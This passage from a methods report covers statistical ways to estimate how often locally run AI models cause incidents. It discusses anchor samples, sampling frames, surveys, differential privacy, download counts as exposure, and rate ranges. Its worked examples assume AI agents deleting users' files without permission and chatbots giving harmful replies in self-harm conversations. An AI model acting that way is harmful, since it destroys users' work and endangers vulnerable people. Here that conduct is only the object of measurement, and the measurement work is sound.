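Some developers, such as Moonshot, publish a model's weights and also host the model. The hosted version could serve as the reference population for local copies, because its logs also contain failures that nobody reported.

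Suppose people run 10 million hosted agent sessions in a year. The developer examines 20,000 at random and finds 10 in which the agent deleted files without permission. That is 1 in 2,000, or about 5,000 incidents across all hosted sessions. Issue trackers and news stories contain 50 of these incidents, so the reporting fraction is 1%. If the same sources contain 30 incidents involving locally run copies of the model, the estimate for local copies is 30 / 0.01 = 3,000. Allowing for chance in the log sample alone, the range is about 1,400 to 5,500.

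The analyst could borrow the hosted version's failure rate instead of the reporting fraction. At 1 failure per 2,000 sessions, 4 million local sessions would produce 2,000 incidents. Unless the two results differ by chance, at least one assumption is wrong. Local copies may fail more often than the hosted version, or their users may report a larger share of incidents.

The two calculations could agree even if both assumptions were wrong. With 20 local reports, both would give 2,000 incidents. But if local copies failed twice as often as assumed and their users reported half the assumed share of incidents, there would be 4,000 incidents and still 20 reports.

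| What must match | How local use may differ |
|---|---|
| Users | More programmers, and more people with confidential data |
| Tasks | More private documents and offline work, with different failures and different consequences |
| Model and safeguards | Compressed or fine-tuned copies, and filters that users have removed |
| Reporting habits | No company to complain to, no shared conversation links, and often no visible model name |

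Modified copies and missing safeguards probably make local failures more frequent, so using the hosted failure rate would underestimate the total. Using the hosted reporting fraction would also underestimate it if local users report a smaller share of their failures. Both errors seem likely for office workers using a packaged local product. Programmers are harder to predict, since they may notice more failures and readily file bug reports, but they may also restore their files from a backup and tell nobody.

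An analyst can improve the match by comparing the same version, the same kind of task and the same severity. The analyst should exclude reports sent through a button in the hosted product, because local users may have no such button. Reweighting the hosted sessions to resemble local use would also help, but only if someone knows what people do with local copies.

Hosted logs also lack the outcomes that medical records in the Vaccine Safety Datalink contain. A reviewer could see from the logs that a summary omitted an allergy, but not whether the patient received penicillin. Suppose 10,000 hosted summaries omit an allergy, 200 patients are harmed as a result, and people report 20 of those harms. Dividing 20 by 10,000 gives a reporting fraction of 0.2%, although people reported 10% of the harms. Using 0.2% to correct 6 reports of harm from local copies would give an estimate of 3,000 harmed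 patients instead of 60.

A closer equivalent of the Datalink would be a group of organizations that run the model on their own machines, keep full logs and let researchers compare the logs with what happened afterwards. Their staff would use local copies for local tasks. But organizations that keep such careful records may catch more errors than a small clinic would.

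## Checking a random sample of installations

An analyst can measure the reporting fraction on local copies instead of borrowing it from a hosted model. This requires an anchor sample, a random sample of installations that investigators check for incidents whether or not anyone has reported one. Estimates from two lists rely on the lists being independent, and drawing the sample at random makes it independent of the reports. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. Investigators need a list of installations to draw from, and the people who run those installations have to agree to an inspection.

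### How a sample completes the reports

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for communities with a complete list of members. In its example, a retirement community offers voluntary tests for an infection on Monday mornings. Residents who feel ill are more likely to come, so the results are a poor guide to how common the infection is. After voluntary testing closes, staff pick residents at random from the full list and test them too. Nobody knows beforehand who will be picked, so the selection cannot affect who volunteers. Staff also pick without regard to who volunteered, so apart from chance they select the same share of volunteers as of everyone else.

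With AI incidents, voluntary reports replace the Monday tests. Suppose 20,000 clinics each have one installation of a local program that summarizes referral letters, and all have enrolled in a safety scheme. In three months they report 100 incidents in which a summary left out an allergy and the patient received, or nearly received, the drug. After the deadline for reports, investigators draw 1,000 installations at random, compare the summaries with the letters and prescriptions, and find 12 incidents that nobody had reported. The sample covers 5% of the installations, so each of the 12 represents 20:

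**estimated total = reported incidents + unreported incidents in the sample / sampling fraction**

This gives 100 + 12 / 0.05 = 340 incidents, of which clinics reported 29%. Chance enters only through the 12:

**standard error = √(unreported incidents in the sample × (1 − sampling fraction)) / sampling fraction**

The standard error here is √(12 × 0.95) / 0.05, or about 68, which gives a symmetrical 95% interval of 208 to 472 incidents. An asymmetrical interval runs from about 225 to 520, which corresponds to a reporting fraction of 19% to 44%. If some clinics have several incidents each, the estimate is still sound, but this formula understates the standard error.

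Using the reports makes the estimate more precise than the sample alone would. A sample of 1,000 should also contain about 5 of the 100 reported incidents, making 17 in all. Dividing 17 by the sampling fraction, 0.05, gives 340 again, but with a standard error of 80. The two-list formula also gives 100 × 17 / 5 = 340, but its standard error is about 125 because it uses the five matches to estimate the sampling fraction, which the investigators already know. Lyles and colleagues found a similar gain in simulations of 500 people, 50 of them ill. When a tenth of the people were sampled, the standard deviation of the estimates was 20 cases for the sample alone and 14 for the combined method. People with symptoms were far more likely to volunteer for a test, but the estimator did not require that information.

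Doerfler and colleagues applied a version of the method to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had returned. Reviewers then read the medical records of a random 200 patients and found 19 more. The study estimated a total of about 162 recurrences, with an interval of 130 to 204, so the hospitals had reported roughly 40% of them. The hospitals recorded the recurrences they found but not the patients they had cleared. Incident reports are similar because people don't file them when nothing goes wrong.

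Doerfler and colleagues also point out that an analyst can merge any number of reporting sources into one list before adding the sample. This removes the main difficulty with lists of AI incidents, which is that news databases, issue trackers and regulators' files can copy from one another. The copying doesn't matter as long as the analyst counts each incident once and knows which installation it came from.

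### When the checks are wrong

The estimate assumes that investigators find every incident in the sample and flag nothing else. This is hard even with medical records. In Atlanta, fifteen of the reported recurrences were also in the random sample. Earlier reviewers had confirmed all fifteen, but the sample's reviewers rejected three of them under the same protocol.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, correct for such errors with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a check detects, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it correctly clears. Among installations without a report, the corrected share with an incident is:

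**(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the clinic example, the sample should contain about 995 installations without a report, and the investigators flagged 12 of them. The total then depends on how good the checks were:

| Incidents that checks detect | Clean installations wrongly flagged | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 340 |
| 60% | None | 500 |
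| All | 0.5% | 241 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 336 |

When incidents are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than missed incidents. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces about five false incidents among nearly a thousand clean installations, and a rate of 1.2% could account for all 12 incidents found. Investigators should therefore have a second person confirm each incident, which takes little work because there are so few.

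Missed incidents are harder to correct for because, unlike for medical tests, nobody publishes the sensitivity of an investigator reading a clinic's files. The investigators could measure it by mixing summaries with known omissions into the files and counting how many they catch. This would not cover incidents that left no trace. If the clinic has deleted the summary, or never saved it, the investigator can see that the patient received penicillin but not why.

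Voluntary reports also contain errors. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, multiply the number of reports by the share that are genuine, which they estimate from the reported cases that are also in the random sample. The clinic example has only about five such reports, so investigating all 100 would be better.

### Where the list of installations could come from

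Nobody knows who is running most open-weight models. A download site can count downloads, but one download can end up on a thousand machines or on none. To draw a random sample, an analyst needs a list of people or machines to draw from, called a sampling frame, and the estimate covers only those on the list.

| Frame | What the list contains | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A company's device fleet | Work computers and the programs on them | Hobbyists, small firms, employees' own machines |
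| App-store customers | Accounts that installed an app containing a local model | People who download models directly |
| Hospitals or schools | Institutions on an official register | Private users and staff who use a model without permission |
| A survey panel | People who have agreed to answer surveys | People who don't know they use a local model |

Company computers are the easiest place to start. Many employers already use software that lists the programs on every work computer, and they can require staff to cooperate. The list may omit a model that an employee downloaded as an ordinary file. App store operators can see which accounts installed an app, but they would have to contact customers themselves or share their details, and they have little reason to do either. Registers of hospitals or schools are public and complete, but investigators would first have to ask each institution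 whether it runs a local model.

Survey panels cover the general public but contain few people who knowingly run a model themselves. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by the British research institute NatCen, describes a good panel, whose members came from random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey. In late 2024, NatCen invited 5,650 members to a survey on AI, and 3,513 took part, 222 of them by telephone. In 2025/2026, 56% of UK adults had used AI that produces humanlike text or speech, according to DSIT, the UK government's technology department. If 2% of the 3,513 participants had run a local model, that would be about 70 people, and at the rate in the clinic example, one of them would have had an incident.

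Inviting more members would solve this only until the panel ran out of people from small demographic groups. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that the organizers of the same survey wanted at least 380 Black or Black British participants, but the panel had only 353. They invited all of them, and 198 took part.

Investigators must also know which reports came from installations on the list. Public databases rarely include the clinic's name, so investigators can instead ask staff at each sampled site whether anyone reported the incident and where. In the example, staff would say that they had reported 5 of the 17 incidents. The estimated reporting rate is again 29%, but with an interval of roughly 10% to 56%.

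### Refusal and observation

Lyles and colleagues require that almost nobody in the sample refuse. NatCen's panel members had already agreed to take surveys, but 38% of those invited to this one did not complete it. Many more people would probably refuse an inspection of their private files.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 clinics let the investigators in, and those 600 have 12 unreported incidents. If the other 400 have incidents at the same rate, the total is 500. If their rate is half as high, the total is 420, and if it is three times as high, the total is 820. An analyst can't tell from the sample which rate is right. Clinics with something to hide have a reason to refuse, and so do people who chose a local model to keep their data private. The analyst can still give a minimum of 340 by assuming that the clinics that refused had no unreported incidents. Making checks a condition of a purchase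 contract or of public funding would do more to solve the problem of refusals than any statistical adjustment.

Clinics that expect an inspection may also check their summaries more carefully, or report incidents they would otherwise have ignored. If inspectors draw the sample after the reporting period, a clinic learns of its selection too late to change its behavior during that period. But all 20,000 clinics know that they have joined a scheme with inspections, which could make them more careful than clinics outside it. The estimate would then be right for the group but too low for other clinics. Waiting to draw the sample also loses evidence, since computers overwrite logs and staff forget.

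### Severe incidents are too rare for small samples

An anchor sample works best for incidents that are fairly common and seldom reported. Suppose the 20,000 clinics had 20 unreported incidents that left a patient in intensive care. A 5% sample would include one of them on average, and 36% of such samples would include none. An analyst who found none still could not rule out about 60 unreported cases.

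Rearranging the standard error shows how large a sample has to be:

**sampling fraction = unreported incidents / (unreported incidents + standard error²)**

To halve the standard error from 68 to 34 for the original 240 unreported incidents, investigators would have to check about 3,400 installations (17%) instead of 1,000. To estimate the 20 severe incidents with a standard error of 5, they would have to check nearly 9,000 (44%).

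Checking more installations where severe incidents are likely can reduce the work. Doerfler and colleagues allow for this by making a separate estimate for each group. If 4,000 of the clinics had 16 of the 20 severe cases, spending 900 of the 1,000 checks on those clinics would find three or four cases instead of one. But the other 100 checks would reveal very little about the remaining 16,000 clinics. For deaths and other grave harms, which people report more often, it is probably better to spend the money on investigating every report and searching hospital or insurance records.

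### Asking people about harm

A survey is much cheaper than an inspection. Criminologists have long used surveys to count crimes that never reach the police. The US National Crime Victimization Survey, for example, asks people in a random sample of households about crimes in the past six months and whether the police learned of them. The second question yields a reporting fraction directly. A similar survey about local models could ask:

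- In the past three months, has an AI program on your own computer or phone deleted, changed or sent something without your permission?
- Did the program work without an internet connection?
- Did you or anyone else report this, and to whom?

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked about incidents in this form. Several asked about harm from AI in general, and their results range from 22% to 67%, largely because they measured different things.

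The highest figure comes from the British panel survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that 67% of people had experienced, at least a few times, online harms that may have been AI-generated. These included false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%). Seeing a fake video counts as harm here, even if it fooled nobody. For each type of harm, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw.

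A poll for Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, asked about consequences instead. According to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 23% of AI users said that wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem. This is closer to an incident count, but the most common problem was embarrassment (30%), followed by financial loss (25%) and health scares (24%). The share would be considerably lower under a case definition that required injury or financial loss.

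*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 22% of US users of large language models said they had felt manipulated. This answer describes a feeling and gives no date or event that an investigator could check. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a 47-country study of more than 48,000 people that used broader wording. Melbourne Business School reports that an average of 37% of Australians had "personally experienced or observed" negative outcomes from AI. Because this wording includes observers, ten colleagues who watched an agent delete one shared folder could all say yes.

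Opinion polls are even less useful. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support, but most respondents to such a question are judging other people's experiences.

Existing detailed questionnaires have gone only to volunteers. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm and asked people who reported on someone else's behalf about that person's age, country, beliefs and type of harm. The form listed ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, and anyone reporting another product had to choose "Other" and type its name. Researchers could use the form to survey incidents if they gave it to a random sample and added a question about where the model ran.

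In any survey, people can only report failures they noticed, a limit that inspections avoid. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026). Some of that information was probably wrong, and the people it misled would still say it had helped. Surveys can also overcount recent incidents, because people often think an old event happened more recently than it did.

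### Protecting people who answer

Staff who admit to a harmful mistake take a risk, and some will deny it. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, which protects people by making individual answers uncertain. In a common version, each person secretly flips a coin. After heads they answer truthfully. After tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but about a quarter of all respondents will say "yes" because of the coins alone, so:

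**share with an incident = 2 × (share answering yes − 0.25)**

Because incidents are rare, the coin flips make the estimate too noisy to be useful. If the clinics had 340 incidents in total and 1,000 clinics answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be 80 incidents. With the coins it would be about 550, and the analyst could easily get a negative estimate. Matching the precision of the direct question would take more than 40,000 clinics, twice as many as there are. A version in which people tell the truth five times out of six has a standard error of about 225 but protects them less.

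The method also depends on people following the rules. About 250 of the 1,000 should say "yes" because of the coins. If just five of them say "no" to avoid looking guilty, the estimate falls by 200 incidents. Randomized response is therefore better suited to common behavior, such as whether staff use a local model without permission.

Software can flip the coins instead. Under local differential privacy, a device randomizes its answer before sending anything, so even the company that collects the data never has the true one. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection:

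**probability of a report given one true answer ≤ e^ε × probability of the same report given any other**

With the two coins, a device that had an incident reports "yes" three-quarters of the time, and a device that had none reports "yes" a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Apple uses local differential privacy to learn which emoji people type, and Google built a system that uses it for the Chrome browser.

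If all 20,000 installations sent one such answer, the standard error would be about 122. Openly checking 1,000 installations would be more precise. The comparison changes with scale, because the noise grows only with the square root of the number of devices. Among 10 million phones with the same rate of incidents, the total would be 170,000 and the standard error about 2,700. An incident that affected one phone in 100,000 would still be undetectable, because the 100 affected phones would be far fewer than the standard error.

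Local differential privacy has other limits. The device has to recognize the incident, so the method cannot count a missed allergy. If a device sends a newly randomized answer to the same question every week, it gradually reveals the true answer, because the noise averages out. The method is also a form of telemetry, so it does not work on machines that are never online or on copies from which users have removed it.

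The last option is to ask users to donate their logs. Reviewers can find failures that nobody noticed, and users can delete anything private before sending them. But donors choose themselves, so they may not be typical. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 clinics donate logs containing 40 incidents, while the other 16,000 clinics have 300. Multiplying 40 by five gives an estimate of 200 incidents, with an interval of about 145 to 255, but the true number is 340. More donors of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

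| Method | Who takes part | Standard error | Can it find failures that nobody noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection combined with reports | 1,000 random clinics | 68 | Yes |
| Direct survey question | 1,000 random clinics | 80 | No |
| Randomized response with two coins | 1,000 random clinics | 550 | No |
| Local differential privacy, ε of 1.1 | All 20,000 installations | 122 | Only if the software detects them |
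| Donated logs | 4,000 volunteers | 28, plus an unknown bias | Yes |

Donated logs can still improve the estimate if the analyst treats them as another source of voluntary reports. The analyst would add the 40 incidents to the 100 reported ones, remove duplicates, and use the anchor sample to estimate only the incidents missing from both sources. Investigators could also ask everyone in a random sample directly about incidents, then inspect the records of a randomly chosen subset to learn how many incidents people had failed to mention. If they sampled 1,000 clinics and inspected 200, they would expect only three or four incidents in the inspected group, so this combination needs a larger sample or a more common kind of failure.

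## Turning an incident count into a rate

Driverless cars in the United States had 537 recorded crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, their annual mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone with only the crash counts might conclude that the cars had become almost twice as dangerous.

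Like those crash counts, an estimated total of a local model's incidents cannot show whether the model is dangerous or just widely used until the analyst divides the total by exposure.

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes driverless cars as the one area of AI where this problem largely does not exist, because regulators can observe both crashes and miles driven. Even there, Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the miles. The industry's published totals did not match calendar years, so they filled the gaps with milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and two estimates of its market share. Nobody records an equivalent of miles driven for local models.

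### Incidents per what?

Santoro lists three ways to measure exposure to AI in a hospital: by model outputs, by decisions in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and by patient visits during which an AI system was running. Each gives a different rate for the same harms.

The choice matters just as much for the 20,000 clinics in the earlier example, which had an estimated 340 missed-allergy incidents in three months. Suppose each clinic summarized 500 letters in that time and one letter in ten listed a drug allergy:

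| Unit of exposure | Amount | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Installations | 20,000 | 17 per thousand |
| Summaries | 10 million | 34 per million |
| Summaries of letters that list an allergy | 1 million | 340 per million |

The last row is the best measure of how well the model handles allergies, because a summary can omit an allergy only if the letter mentions one. The first row is more useful to an insurer that covers clinics.

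Changing the unit can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two agent programs each have 10,000 installations. Each installation of the first program runs 100 sessions a month, and each installation of the second runs 10. In one month, the first program causes 100 incidents and the second causes 20. The first has five times as many incidents per installation, but the second has twice as many per session. A buyer who wants to know which program is safer for a given task needs the rate per session, but public data on local models rarely include session counts.

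### What a download count measures

Hugging Face downloads are the most widely available measure of open-weight model use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. They report a total of over 3 billion downloads in one place and 2.04 billion in another, where they add up models from China, the United States and Europe. They removed unusual spikes from the older data, which may account for part of the gap.

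Hugging Face's download figures count requests for files, not people or machines. *Models Download Stats* explains that the site picks certain files in each model's folder, often a short settings file, and counts every request for one of them as a download, even if the request only asks about the file without fetching it. A server that restarts 50 times a day and checks the settings file each time could therefore add 50 downloads a day. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the figures are not deduplicated by user.

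Much of this traffic is automatic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads because outdated software keeps loading them. vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. To reduce the effect of automatic downloads, Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025. In some analyses, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old.

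Cleaning download data can change which model family looks more popular. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 9.6% of downloads to DeepSeek's account and 4.6% to the account for Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Lambert and Brand, who did not deduplicate by user, counted 325 million downloads for Qwen by September 2025 and 128 million for DeepSeek by January 2026. The two studies cover different models and dates, so deduplication may not explain the whole reversal. But if both families had the same number of incidents, Qwen would have the higher incident rate per download using the first study's figures and the lower rate using the second's.

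Newer download totals also vary. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had reached 3 billion downloads. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million by March. At February's rate of 154 million a month, the total would have been about 1.8 billion by mid-August. The remaining 1.2 billion or so must come from faster growth or a different way of counting.

Other errors make download counts too low. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and install it throughout its network, that cloud services keep stored copies, and that people get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite, a member of Hugging Face's research-data group, says there is no single true count because of stored copies, changing internet addresses, VPNs and the later removal of spam. Users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing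 day-over-day for multiple public models* noticed that supposedly cumulative totals had fallen.

Download counts are probably least reliable for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because developers load these most often in automated tests. Models of this size are also the most likely to run on an ordinary computer, and they account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

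Downloads also don't show what people do with a model afterwards. Lambert and Brand argue that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data they found, including traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. But the share of OpenRouter traffic going to Meta's Llama family, among each month's ten most-used open models, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025, and Llama still ranked second in total downloads in March 2026. People may still run Llama at home, but OpenRouter would not show that use, and downloads don't measure it directly.

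To turn downloads into active installations, an analyst has to make several assumptions. Suppose a model has 1 million downloads:

| Step | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads that created a new installation | 20% | 50% |
| Those installations still in use | 25% | 50% |
| Machines that each downloaded copy ended up on | 1 | 2 |
| Active installations | 50,000 | 500,000 |

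None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they leave a tenfold range. A developer could narrow the first one by buying request logs from Hugging Face, in which a code replaces each user's identity or internet address. The logs would show roughly how many different users downloaded the model and which requests only checked a file, but not how many machines a company installed it on or who deleted it a week later.

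### Copies under other names

Many people who run a model at home download a version that someone other than its developer has compressed or converted for a program such as LM Studio. Longpre and colleagues found that three accounts that repackage models this way, including LM Studio's own community account, had over 22% of recent downloads. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that publishes models compressed or prepared for fine-tuning.

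The exposure figure must cover the same copies of the model as the case definition. Suppose a model has 400,000 active installations from its developer and 600,000 from repackagers, and together they have 200 incidents. The rate is 0.2 per thousand installations, but an analyst who counted only the developer's installations would calculate 0.5. In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues address this problem by crediting each download to the original model, which requires knowing which model each copy came from.

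Repackaged copies can also inflate download counts. Many are in GGUF, a file format popular for local use, and one folder may contain the same model at several levels of compression. Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately, so someone who copies a folder with ten versions adds ten downloads.

### Phones and surveys

For a model built into a phone, the number of phones shipped is a starting point, but it only sets an upper limit on how many are exposed. Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 100 million phones that can run a summary feature. If 80% are still in use, 70% of those are set to a supported language, and half of those have the feature switched on, then 28 million phones are exposed. Dividing the incident count by 100 million instead would give less than a third of the actual rate. The manufacturer may know all of these shares, but outsiders usually know at most the number shipped.

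Surveys can reach people whom download counts miss, but they are prone to error when measuring rare behavior. If 2% of the 3,513 people in the British panel survey had run a local model, sampling error alone would give a range of about 1.5% to 2.5%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But many people do not know where a model runs. If just 1% of everyone else wrongly said yes, the survey result would be about 3%, overstating the number of users by about half. Asking for the name of the program would catch some of these mistakes.

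### From a handful of cases to 4 million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues show what an analyst can do with better exposure data. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, neither news database held more than six individual cases for 2025. They therefore made separate estimates of how many conversations US users had about self-harm and how many of those conversations included a bad reply from the chatbot, mostly using figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT.

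The estimate started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, took the roughly 18% who live in the United States, and used OpenAI's share of web traffic to scale that number up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to each week's users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

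The last step was the share of bad replies. From OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations of this kind, the researchers inferred that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The results were:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
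| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Chatbots gave more harmful replies in total but fewer per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating" and have medium confidence in it.

Dividing the six news cases by the estimated 4 million conversations would not give a reporting fraction, because the two figures are in different units. Most of the news cases are people who died or hurt themselves, while the estimate counts conversations in which a chatbot replied badly, whatever happened next. One person can have many such conversations, and a conversation that lasts more than a week may be counted more than once.

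The estimate also assumes that users of every chatbot resemble ChatGPT users, even though ChatGPT's market share was falling and companion apps popular with teenagers may respond differently. It applies a proportion published in October 2025 to both years, and OpenAI gave no test results for models older than GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024.

Some of these assumptions affect the trend more than others. The researchers calculated harmful conversations by multiplying the exposure estimate by the share of bad replies, so an error in the number of users appears in both figures and cancels out of the rate. The fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, which may be unrepresentative, and on when people talked to those models.

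This calculation can't be repeated for local models because all three inputs came from a company that runs its model for users. Download counts are a poor substitute for weekly user counts. Nobody can see what share of local conversations concern self-harm, and laboratory tests of the published model don't cover modified copies. Using ChatGPT's 0.15% share would make the estimate too low by a factor of four if people prefer local models for private subjects and the true share is 0.6%.

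### Four levels of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of harm and exposure into four tiers. The local equivalents in the last column are suggestions:

| Tier | Source of the figure | Example from the paper | Possible local equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Driverless-car crashes reported to the US regulator | Full logs from one company's own computers |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Self-harm conversations | Active installations estimated from downloads and a survey |
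| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition | Share of users who have removed a model's filters |
| 4 | No estimate | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies | Incidents on machines that never go online |

A rate gets the same confidence rating as the weaker of its two figures, the incident count and the number it is divided by. The driverless-car rate gets only medium confidence because, although its crash count comes directly from a regulator, the number it is divided by is less certain.

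An estimate drops to the fourth tier if experts cannot agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The researchers' software also does not give a trend from a news database when either year has fewer than three full matches. Under that rule, the AI Incident Database could not have supported the self-harm trend on its own, because it had only two matches for 2024.

The cyberattack case shows why it can be right to give no estimate even when data is plentiful. Recorded breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop probably reflects a change in who contributed data. Nobody counts failed attacks, so exposure was also unknown. The researchers thought attacks were probably increasing but declined to say whether the rate was increasing too.

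Deliberate misuse of local models poses a similar difficulty, because a fraudster's failed attempts leave no more trace than a hacker's. An analyst should therefore be more willing to estimate a rate for accidents than for attacks.

### When a trend survives a bad denominator

An analyst who cannot estimate the rate may still be able to tell whether it is rising. If active installations are always a tenth of downloads, using downloads makes the rate ten times too low in both years, and the comparison between years is still correct. The same applies to a constant reporting fraction. In full, the change in the rate is:

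**true change in rate = (change in reports / change in downloads) × (old reporting fraction / new reporting fraction) × (old installations per download / new installations per download)**

"Change" here means the new figure divided by the old one. Suppose reports of a model deleting files rise from 40 to 120 in a year while downloads rise from 1 million to 2 million. What happened to the true rate depends on the last two terms:

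| What else changed | True change in the rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Up 50% |
| Reporting fraction rose from 2% to 4% | Down 25% |
| Installations per download fell from 10% to 5% | Up 200% |
| Both | Up 50% |

The reports and downloads are identical in all four rows, so they cannot show which row is true.

Both terms can change quickly. Publicity can alter the reporting fraction within weeks, as it may have done with the antidepressant in New Zealand. Installations per download may be falling because software is making more of the requests. Hugging Face says that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have sent it tens of millions of requests, though not all were downloads.

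A change in method can do the same. Lambert and Brand report that downloads grew sixfold between March 2025 and March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. But they filtered out unusual spikes only in the data up to July 2025, so some of the growth could be spikes that they would previously have removed. If incidents had tripled over that year, the rate per download would appear to have halved, and part of that drop could come from the change in filtering.

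The mix of users can also change the overall rate. Suppose compressed copies of a model cause 4 incidents per thousand installations a year and full-size copies cause 1. If the share of compressed copies grows from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 1.6 to 2.8 per thousand, although neither version has become less safe. Separate rates for each version would show this. Santoro similarly argues for separate rates in healthcare by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

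A trend is most credible when the analyst uses the same sources and rules in both years, the change is large, and no major news story or new reporting channel appeared in between. The analyst can also compare types of reports that publicity should affect equally. If reports of deleted files triple while reports of every other fault with the same program stay level, a general rise in reporting probably isn't the cause, though a news story about deleted files could be.

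### One estimate from start to finish

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a local agent program deleted users' files without permission in 2026. After removing duplicates and doubtful entries, the analyst has 30 reports. A small anchor sample suggests that people report between one incident in ten and one in thirty, so there were between 300 and 900 incidents. The program had 1 million downloads, which corresponds to 50,000 to 500,000 active installations under the assumptions above.

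The lowest possible rate combines the fewest incidents with the most installations, and the highest does the reverse:

**300 / 500,000 = 0.6 per thousand installations**

**900 / 50,000 = 18 per thousand installations**

The top of the range is 30 times the bottom, because the threefold uncertainty about incidents multiplies the tenfold uncertainty about installations.

This may be too cautious, since both figures would have to be at opposite extremes at once. Mengesha and colleagues instead treat each figure as a middle value that could be too high or too low by some factor. The middle of 300 to 900 on this scale is about 520, give or take a factor of 1.7, and the middle of 50,000 to 500,000 is about 158,000, give or take a factor of 3.2. If the two errors are independent, they combine as:

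**ln(combined factor) = √[(ln 1.73)² + (ln 3.16)²]**

The combined factor is about 3.6, so the rate of 3.3 per thousand has a range of about 0.9 to 12. This narrower range is valid only if the original ranges are real 95% intervals. Here the installation count came from guesses about how people use downloads, so the analyst should publish the wider range of 0.6 to 18 as the main result.

Measuring the number of installations next would narrow the range more than measuring the number of incidents. If the number of installations were known to be 158,000, the range would shrink to between 1.9 and 5.7 incidents per thousand installations. Knowing that there were exactly 520 incidents would leave it at 1.0 to 10.4.

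A range as wide as 0.6 to 18 incidents per 1,000 installations per year is still enough to make some decisions. If the average incident costs a user $500 in lost work, the expected loss is between 30 cents and $9 per installation per year. If the program's maker could add a confirmation step before deletions for 10 cents per installation, and this prevented at least half of the incidents, it would be worth doing even at the lowest rate. A backup service that costs $20 per installation is not worth buying for this purpose alone, even at the highest rate. The range is too wide to determine whether a $3 safeguard would be worth buying.

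It also cannot show that this program is safer than a rival with 4 incidents per thousand or that the program meets a limit of 5 per thousand. But the program would exceed a regulator's limit of 0.1 per thousand under every combination of assumptions.

### What to publish with the estimate

In interviews and a survey by Mengesha and colleagues, people who work on AI risk said what would make them trust such results: a method they could reproduce, clear rules for inclusion, an open account of reporting bias and missing data, and consistency over time. For a rate of local-model incidents, the analyst should publish:

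- the case definition, including the period, the place, and whether near misses and modified copies count;
- each source, the date of the search, and the number of entries before and after removing duplicates and doubtful cases;
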